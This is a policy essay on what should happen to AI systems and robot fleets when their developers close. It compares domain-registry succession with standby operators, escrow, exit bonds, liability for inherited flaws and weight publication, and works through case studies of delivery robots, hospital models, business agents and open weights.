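The registry program depends on standard functions, on data that are easy to move, and on one organization with the power to redirect everything.

Every registry does the same five jobs using the same protocols, so Nominet already knew how to run .wed. The nearest AI equivalent is a hosted chatbot model, because a business can often switch its software to another company's model, though the replacement will behave differently. Robot fleets have much less in common with one another. A regulator could standardize only the commands that an emergency operator needs most, such as those to locate a robot, park it and switch it off, and let companies keep the rest of their designs private.

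A registry's data are mostly lists, which a new operator can load onto its own servers. A deposit for an AI system has to hold much more, and the engineers who receive it still have to learn how the system works. More fundamentally, robot software becomes more dangerous over time if it is left unchanged, while a list of names stays accurate. Nominet could leave .wed almost untouched for years, but whoever took over the robots would have to start writing patches almost at once.

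ICANN has a contract with each of these registries and can redirect an entire domain with one change to the root zone. A robot company normally controls its own cloud account, domain name and signing key, and no outside body can reassign all three. Lawmakers could require the company to agree in advance to such a transfer as a condition of putting robots on public pavements. But anyone who gained control of the transfer mechanism could take over every fleet, which would make it a target for thieves. Dividing control between two or three holders would reduce that danger but slow the handover, and the 20-hour delay of April 2017 happened even though control was not divided.

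In the earlier example, three years of care and collection for the 2,000 robots would cost $5.75 million, about 19 times the largest registry guarantee. A program like ICANN's would therefore suit the first weeks after a company exits, when someone has to park the robots and secure the keys. Keeping the fleet in service for three years would require a successor with engineers and a reason to keep operating it.

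### Who could take over

| Successor | Competence | Money | Legal authority | Flaws it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Good if it hires the engineers | Sales, if the product still earns any | Owns the code and keys | Often avoids old claims, but answers for what it does next |
| Competitor under contract | High, after training | A bond or fund | Needs a license from the estate or a statute | Will want a limit on its liability |
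| Owners' association | Often good at repairs, weaker on software | Members' fees | None without keys and a license | One large claim could bankrupt it |
| Customer | Knows its own use of the system | Its own budget | Only over its own copies or devices | Already answers for how it uses the system |
| Public body | Usually has to hire experts | Taxes or an industry fund | A statute can grant it | Depends on the statute |

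A buyer is the best successor for a product that still makes money, but it has every reason to drop one that doesn't.

A competitor has engineers who do similar work every day, but it also has a motive to move customers to its own product, and it would see a rival's trade secrets. ICANN's contract with CIRA, a standby operator, lists domains that ICANN may not assign to it, and if a standby operator has a conflict of interest, ICANN picks another. An emergency operator may bid to become the permanent successor, but it must first supply operating information for the other bidders. Both rules would work well for AI. A fall in AI investment is a harder problem, because it could leave the competitor as short of money as the company it is supposed to rescue.

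The Fisker owners' association kept many of its members' cars running, so owners can be capable successors to a manufacturer. To do this, they need to own their products outright and have enough members to pay for the work. An association also represents its members rather than the public, and owners of delivery robots may care more about late deliveries than about robots blocking ramps.

A customer is the only candidate for new operator that is certain to be there the day after the company exits. A hospital, for example, can immediately restrict how its staff use an image-reading model, or switch it off, without anyone's permission, but it usually can't repair the model.

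A public body can act for pedestrians as well as customers, but developers who expect the state to take over have less reason to plan for their own exit. A regulator that ran the robots would also have to inspect its own work. ICANN, a nonprofit, avoids this problem by leaving the operation to Nominet and keeping the power to appoint, test and replace the operator. A council or safety agency would do well to copy this arrangement, hiring a competitor to run the robots until a buyer appears.

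### Liability for inherited flaws

A new operator may find that the robots it takes over have had a braking fault since they left the factory. The operator didn't cause the fault, but it is now deploying the robots.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back into service counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes didn't affect. A company that replaced a robot's wheel could readily use this defense, but one that retrained its driving model would struggle to, because retraining can change how the robot behaves in any situation.

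The rule is fair to injured people, who need somebody to sue. But it may discourage an operator from attempting the larger repairs an orphaned system needs. Suppose a competitor would earn $1.5 million a year for looking after the fleet and estimates a 5% chance each year of a $10 million claim over an old fault. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, a third of its fee. It would ask for more money, confine itself to parking the robots, or decline the job.

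ICANN's contract limits the emergency operator's liability, except when the operator breaches its duties on personal data. A similar clause could protect a robot operator against claims by the regulator that hired it, but it wouldn't bind an injured pedestrian, who never signed the contract.

Lawmakers could protect a new operator from claims over inherited flaws for its first 90 days, provided it followed an agreed safety plan. Money the developer had set aside would compensate anyone hurt in that time, who would otherwise have to bear their own losses. After 90 days, the operator would have had a chance to inspect the system and should be liable for harm caused by flaws in what it keeps running. The protection should not be permanent, because the operator would then have little reason to look for faults.

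### Publishing the code or weights

A developer that publishes its code or model weights in effect hands the system over to everyone. It doesn't need a buyer, and a later bankruptcy can't undo the release. Owners can hire any engineer to work on the system, and researchers can look for faults without asking permission. A release can even restore a product that its maker had declared finished, as OpenMoxie did. A small company in its last week may not be able to afford any other remedy.

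*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, describes real benefits of publishing the weights of advanced models, including wider access and more research. It also reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which gives a sense of how fast copies spread.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that they have, in CFG's phrase, "no undo button". Users can remove the model's safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident when they train it further for a harmless task. If somebody later finds that the model gives dangerous medical advice, no company or court can withdraw it, because each person with a copy decides whether to stop using it. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 couldn't have recalled downloaded copies.

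Publishing a model's weights also gives nobody a duty to maintain the system. Cooley's 2026 guidance implies that a hospital that downloads a model whose developer has closed takes on the developer's work. The five years of liability in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 model bill would achieve little if the developer published the weights on its last day in business.

A physical product can still be stopped after its code is published. A council officer can switch off a robot, for example. Publishing the signing key as well would be dangerous. Any owner could then install a fix, but a stranger who had bought the lapsed update domain could install harmful software. A safer final update would cancel the old key and let each owner load a new one while standing at the robot. Published code also helps attackers find flaws in machines that nobody patches, so owners should have a maintainer in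 place before the code is released.

CFG proposes to match openness to demonstrated safety, with fuller release for models that pass tests against specific threats. It notes that voluntary decisions produce odd results. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. CFG concedes that those benchmarks don't measure the same risk, but uses the contrast to argue for common standards. The contrast also weakens the case for withholding the weights of every orphaned model, because that achieves little if anyone can download something equally dangerous.

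The developer must test the system before it shuts down, while it still has staff to run the tests. If the results leave doubt about whether the weights are safe to publish, a vetted operator should get them first. A regulator can still publish the weights a year later if that operator gives up, but it can't take back a model it published too soon. Waiting harms users who have no substitute, and a year would be far too long for a modest system such as Moxie if the release includes a working child filter.

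## Which rules suit which autonomous systems

Stopping on exit, bonds, escrow and standby operators all cost money, and a law that demanded all four from every developer would waste much of it. Five questions help to choose among them:

1. How much harm does stopping the system do? If it does little, the system should stop soon after the developer exits, and nobody has to pay for years of support.
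2. How much harm does the system do if it runs on unattended? The answer limits how long it may wait for a new operator.
3. Who can stop it once the developer has gone? If nobody else can, the rule has to create another way before the system goes on sale.
4. Could anyone else operate it? If not, escrow and a standby operator are a waste of money.
5. How long does it stay in use? A longer life needs a larger bond and more frequent tests of the escrow deposit.

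### Delivery robots

A robot that stops in the wrong place can be dangerous. In January 2026, a Brightline train in Miami ran over a Serve delivery robot that had been stuck on the tracks for 15 minutes, according to The Bear Cave, an investor newsletter critical of Serve. Stopping delivery robots causes little disruption if they can first reach a safe place, because restaurants can go back to human couriers.

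It is worse if the robots keep running, since they cause accidents even while staff supervise them. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. One error can also affect several robots at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of Coco robots that had all rerouted at the same moment. Nobody would write software fixes for a fleet whose company had closed. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that Serve changed its software after crashes at bus shelters so that its robots slow down near shelters.

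A customer can easily stop a few robots. Officials in Salem, Oregon, powered off three security robots after a three-month pilot, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting*. Stopping 2,000 robots in many cities requires someone who has the remote commands and the keys.

A rival could do that for a few months but might not want the fleet for longer. Serve itself has not yet made a profit and expects only $26 million in revenue in 2026, the Miami Herald reports. Used robots do have value to a company that has the software for them. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that Starship, which served more than 60 American campuses, is moving its 1,200 campus robots to other work. They will deliver groceries in Europe and the United States, according to Fierce Sensors' *Freshman trauma*. Starship chose to leave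 while it was solvent, so it had the means and a reason to collect its robots.

The robots should therefore stop on exit, with a standby operator and a $1.17 million bond to pay for three months of support and for collecting the robots. The operator also needs a small escrow deposit containing the signing keys, the control software, the code on the robots and a list of their locations. Depositing everything needed to retrain the driving model would be of little use for a fleet with three months left. Letting the robots run until a buyer appears would be the most harmful choice.

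### A diagnostic model in hospitals

A hospital would find an overnight stop harder. For *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a British NHS trust two months after it withdrew a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. Of the 40 who replied, 28 thought AI benefited patients. Fourteen (35%) reported a logistical burden, up from 26% in the last survey before the withdrawal. Some comments described relief that the tool was gone. Only a fifth of the staff replied, including five who report on X-rays, one of whom had grown reliant on the tool. The survey measured opinions and did not track missed diagnoses. It suggests withdrawal is disruptive but manageable, and Packer and colleagues propose an assessment beforehand, a gradual transition and support afterward.

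Leaving a system running does little harm at first, but the harm can grow unnoticed. Scientific American describes a hospital algorithm that, during the Covid-19 pandemic, became 7 percentage points worse at predicting which patients would die. According to the oncologist who led a study of the algorithm, it failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have an important conversation with a patient. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns that this does not predict how many medical tools will decline.

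A single hospital would be slow to detect such a decline. Suppose an image-reading model used to find 90% of cancers and now finds 83%. The hospital would have to check the model's answers for about 134 patients who turned out to have cancer to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At five such patients a week, this would take about six months. Forty hospitals that pooled their results would have enough patients within a week, although they could miss a fault that affects only one of them, such as a problem with a new scanner.

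Only 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, according to a survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Hospitals that do monitor their AI can act on the problems they find. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports that radiologists stopped relying on a new version of a tool for scoring calcium in the heart's arteries because it gave systematically lower scores than the old one. They could reject the update but presumably not correct it, so an escrow deposit should include earlier versions as well as the latest.

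#### Who could take over the model

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimate in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 55% of American hospitals use AI to help interpret medical images, based on survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Of the hospitals that do, 73% get it only from sources other than the company that supplies their electronic records, so that company usually can't simply take over the AI if its developer closes.

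Among hospitals that use predictive AI, 55% say they developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models. That is still useful experience for maintaining a model whose developer has closed. Hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to say they had developed some of their own. A large hospital group could therefore employ a team to maintain the model for every hospital that uses it, and small independent hospitals would depend on that team.

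The best choice is to hold the model in escrow and release it to one shared operator. Hospitals could keep using the model for six months while they test a replacement, and for longer only if the operator has taken over monitoring. A small bond could pay for those six months. Switching the model off on the day the company closes would do the most harm.

Six months is a judgment, since there is little evidence on how long hospitals need. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) examined 12 deployments of AI for hospital paperwork, scheduling and similar tasks, and found direct evidence of a permanent exit in only one. A Southeast Asian hospital dropped a chatbot after 14 months because few people used it and other systems did the same work. Wang and Wang suggest that a hospital should review whether to stop using a system if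 its vendor disappears, and should have a budget for the transition.

### A hosted agent that manages business accounts

An AI agent might order stock, pay invoices and answer suppliers for 3,000 small shops. If it stops, the owners can do the work by hand or buy a rival product, but a sudden stop could leave a shop unsure whether goods it has paid for are on their way. If the agent keeps running, it may go on spending money with nobody checking its decisions.

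The agent should therefore stop after a 60-day wind-down. It would complete payments that the owner has already approved but start nothing new. It would then send each shop a list of its open orders and every account the agent can access, and give up its logins. If servers, access to a model and a few staff cost $200,000 for the 60 days, a bond for that amount would come to about $67 a shop.

As a second safeguard, banks and suppliers could end an agent's access every 30 days unless the customer renews it. This would work even if the developer closed without shutting anything down. But it would annoy customers whose agents work well, and some would renew access without checking the agent.

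Escrow is nearly useless to a shop that can't run the code, and including the shops' logins in the deposit would be harmful, because one theft could expose all 3,000 businesses. A standby operator would be useful during the wind-down. After that, it should have access only to shops that agree, since they chose to trust the original developer and not its replacement.

### Weights that anyone can download

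Some copies of a published model may stay in use for decades, and the developer can't stop them even while it is in business. How much harm they do depends on whether the holder uses them to sort holiday photographs or to give medical advice.

For open-weight models, putting the weights in escrow is pointless because they are already public. A standby operator would have no central system to take over. Most of the protection has to come from tests before release and from duties on the companies that build the model into their products.

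A fund could still pay a small team to receive reports of flaws, publish warnings and release corrected versions. At $300,000 a year for three years, the fund would need about $850,000 today if the money earns 3% a year. The team could not make anyone install a correction, and many users would probably never hear of it.

The table brings the four systems together.

| | Delivery robots | Hospital model | Hosted business agent | Downloadable weights |
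|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from stopping | Small if they park first | Serious overnight, small after months of preparation | Small after a wind-down | Depends on the use |
| Harm from running on | High within days | Low at first, then rises unnoticed | Unchecked spending | Depends on the use |
| Who can stop it | Whoever has the keys, or anyone beside a robot | Each hospital | Each customer, banks and suppliers | Each holder, for its own copy |
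| Another operator | A rival, for a few months | One team for many hospitals | Rivals offer substitutes | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Time in use | About three years | Years | Weeks after the exit | No limit |
| Best remedy | Stop on exit, with a standby operator, a bond and a small escrow deposit | Escrow for a shared operator, with a six-month limit | Stop after 60 days, with a small bond | Tests before release, duties on deployers and perhaps a fund for warnings |
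| Useless or harmful | Running until a buyer appears | Stopping on the day of exit | Escrow that includes customers' logins | Escrow of the weights, or a standby operator |

### How the robot company fails

Vicarious Surgical, an American company that was developing a surgical robot, took several months to fail. Zhong (2026), in *又一家美国机器人公司，破产了，曾融资20亿*, reports that the company lost $7.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 and had about $3.7 million left at the end of March, enough for about six weeks at that rate. It completed a successful laboratory test in May and looked for a buyer, but in July its investors voted to close it immediately. The robot was still in development, but a company with products in use would have had those months to prepare a handover.

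The delivery-robot company might fail at a similar pace. In this example, it owns and operates all 2,000 robots, 100 in each of 20 cities, and no law or permit specifies what must happen when it closes.

In January the company has enough cash for four months and tells nobody outside. In March an investor withdraws, so the company lays off most of its engineers but keeps the control room, which brings in the revenue. In April a researcher reports a flaw in the robots' modems, and nobody is left to write a fix.

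The money runs out on a Friday evening in early May. The supervisors go home, and the robots lose contact and stop where they are. A council crew that can move ten robots a day needs two working weeks to clear its city. At $300 a robot, each city spends $30,000.

A bankruptcy trustee takes charge that month and finds robots in 20 council yards. In June the cloud company suspends the unpaid account. A rival is interested in the driving model and the incident logs, but the trustee can't find them. In September the cloud company deletes the files, the rival loses interest, and the trustee sells the robots for parts. At five cents on the dollar, each city recovers $1,500. The following year the company's web domain expires, and strangers can register it.

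Suppose the cities had required the chosen remedies, and operating permits that expire after five days, before letting the robots onto their pavements. The company still has four months of cash in January. When the investor withdraws in March, the surety declines to renew the bond, which expires at the end of April. The company can't find a replacement, so the regulator collects the $1.17 million. The surety then demands that sum from the company, which may bring the closure forward by a few weeks. This is a drawback of the rule, because the company might have found a new investor in those weeks.

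When the supervisors leave in May, the standby operator gets the keys from escrow and parks the fleet, as it has rehearsed every year. If the operator fails to park the robots, their permits expire within five days and they park themselves. Once the fleet is parked, the operator builds and installs the modem fix, then restarts deliveries where it has enough staff to supervise them.

In June and July the restaurants arrange other deliveries while the trustee looks for a buyer. If a competent buyer appears, it takes over the fleet and the surety gets back whatever the operator has not spent. Otherwise the operator collects the robots in August and hands them to the trustee. By then, three months of support have cost $375,000 and the collection $600,000, which leaves $195,000 of the bond. The bond would still have been enough if support had cost 50% more.

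At the usual premium of 1 to 3%, this bond would cost about $6 to $18 a robot each year. If the company had a 10% yearly chance of closing, the surety would need to charge about $58 a robot each year to break even. The standby operator's retainer and rehearsals would cost extra.

### Would the rules favor large companies?

*Operational Agency* (2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI, acknowledges that compliance costs are a legitimate challenge for smaller firms and open-source projects, and proposes targeted measures to address them instead of dropping the rules. The worry is justified, since the Texas bonds mainly drove out small drillers.

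Exempting small companies altogether would remove the protection where customers are most likely to need it. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 has this weakness. For robots, fleet size would be a better threshold. If a company with 20 robots shuts down, collecting them would cost about $6,000, which a city could pay, so the company needs no bond.

Larger startups could pay into a shared fund. If 20 companies with 2,000 robots each contributed enough to cover one failure, they would pay about $29 a robot. But several may fail together, and covering three failures in one year would raise that to about $88 a robot. Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* counts at least 29 firms that have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025. It covers the whole Chinese industry, so it doesn't give a failure rate for delivery companies.

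Cities could collect the money as a fee for using the sidewalk. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are already exploring ways to raise revenue from the robots. The fund would need legal protection, or a city short of money might spend it on the sidewalks.

Open-source projects need a different exemption. A university that publishes weights for research has no subscription revenue to pay for a bond, so it makes more sense to put the duties on companies that sell products built on those weights.

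### Can customers protect themselves?

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a general case for governing AI through market mechanisms, including insurance. If customers and insurers demand safe exits, a law may be unnecessary. Hospitals have reason to demand them. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a participant asked whether today's many suppliers would still exist in 5, 10 or 20 years. Columbia Nursing's *Health Care’s AI Bubble Needs to Burst* summarizes a February 2026 commentary that urges health systems to stress-test their suppliers and plan for failures.

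The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that before deploying an AI system, hospitals should decide when they would stop it. It says few hospitals can specify the level of performance at which they would reassess a system. That is one researcher's opinion, but it is consistent with the finding that four in ten American hospitals did no monitoring.

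Large hospital groups can bargain for escrow and probably don't need a law requiring it. Small hospitals would benefit from a standard contract that applies unless both sides agree to something else. The shops that use the business agent could also rely on a standard contract, since they can switch to a rival.

Pedestrians have no contract with the robot company, so they can't bargain for protection. A judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay the damages it might owe, won't choose to pay for their protection either. Trout points to strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability. The case for a mandate is therefore much stronger for robots than for business software.

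### Would foreign developers escape?

Karl Bode, a writer at Techdirt, argued in August 2026 that American restrictions on Chinese drones are trivial to bypass and mainly deprive consumers of cheap products. A government that can't keep these drones out may also seem unlikely to collect a bond from their makers.

But regulators can restrict how a system is used even when they can't enforce rules against its maker. A city, for example, can refuse to let delivery robots operate in public spaces. The City of Boston asks companies that want to test sidewalk robots to keep them to about 5 miles an hour and 150 pounds, and wants to limit their number. It could also require a bond from the local operator, wherever the manufacturer is based. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly places duties on importers and distributors.

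A hospital or importer can refuse to buy a medical model without an escrow agreement. A foreign company that sells a business agent over the internet may have no importer, so domestic banks and suppliers would have to impose the 30-day limit on the agent's access. A foreign developer that publishes weights avoids these rules almost entirely. The government can still regulate hospitals and companies that use the weights, but not people who run them privately.

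### Can regulators price the risk?

Nobody has enough data to say how often an abandoned AI system will injure someone. Supporters of AI insurance expect the data to improve. *AI Governance through Markets* calls cyber risk "a crucial precedent" because insuring it has encouraged better analysis and pricing, though the paper concedes that AI insurance still faces many problems. *Operational Agency* cites the legal scholar Sharkey's prediction that AI liability insurance will develop as cyber insurance did once insurers have structured information about the risks.

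A regulator needs much less information to require an exit bond than to require accident insurance. It has to estimate what it would cost to supervise and collect the robots, and it can ask several possible operators for a price, as ICANN did before it set its guarantees. It doesn't need to know the chance that the company will close, because the surety estimates that when it sets the premium.

The first estimates will still be wrong. If collecting a robot costs $600 instead of $300, the whole job costs $1.575 million and the bond covers 74% of it. The regulator could raise the requirement for other companies after the first real collection. Even a bond that is too small can do some good before the company fails, as the Texas bonds seem to have done.

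Harm from a hospital model is harder to price because it depends on how fast the model declines and how soon someone notices. A six-month limit on unmonitored use avoids the need for a precise figure. The objection holds for downloadable weights, because a regulator would have to predict every use of every copy, and a bond based on that prediction would be arbitrary.
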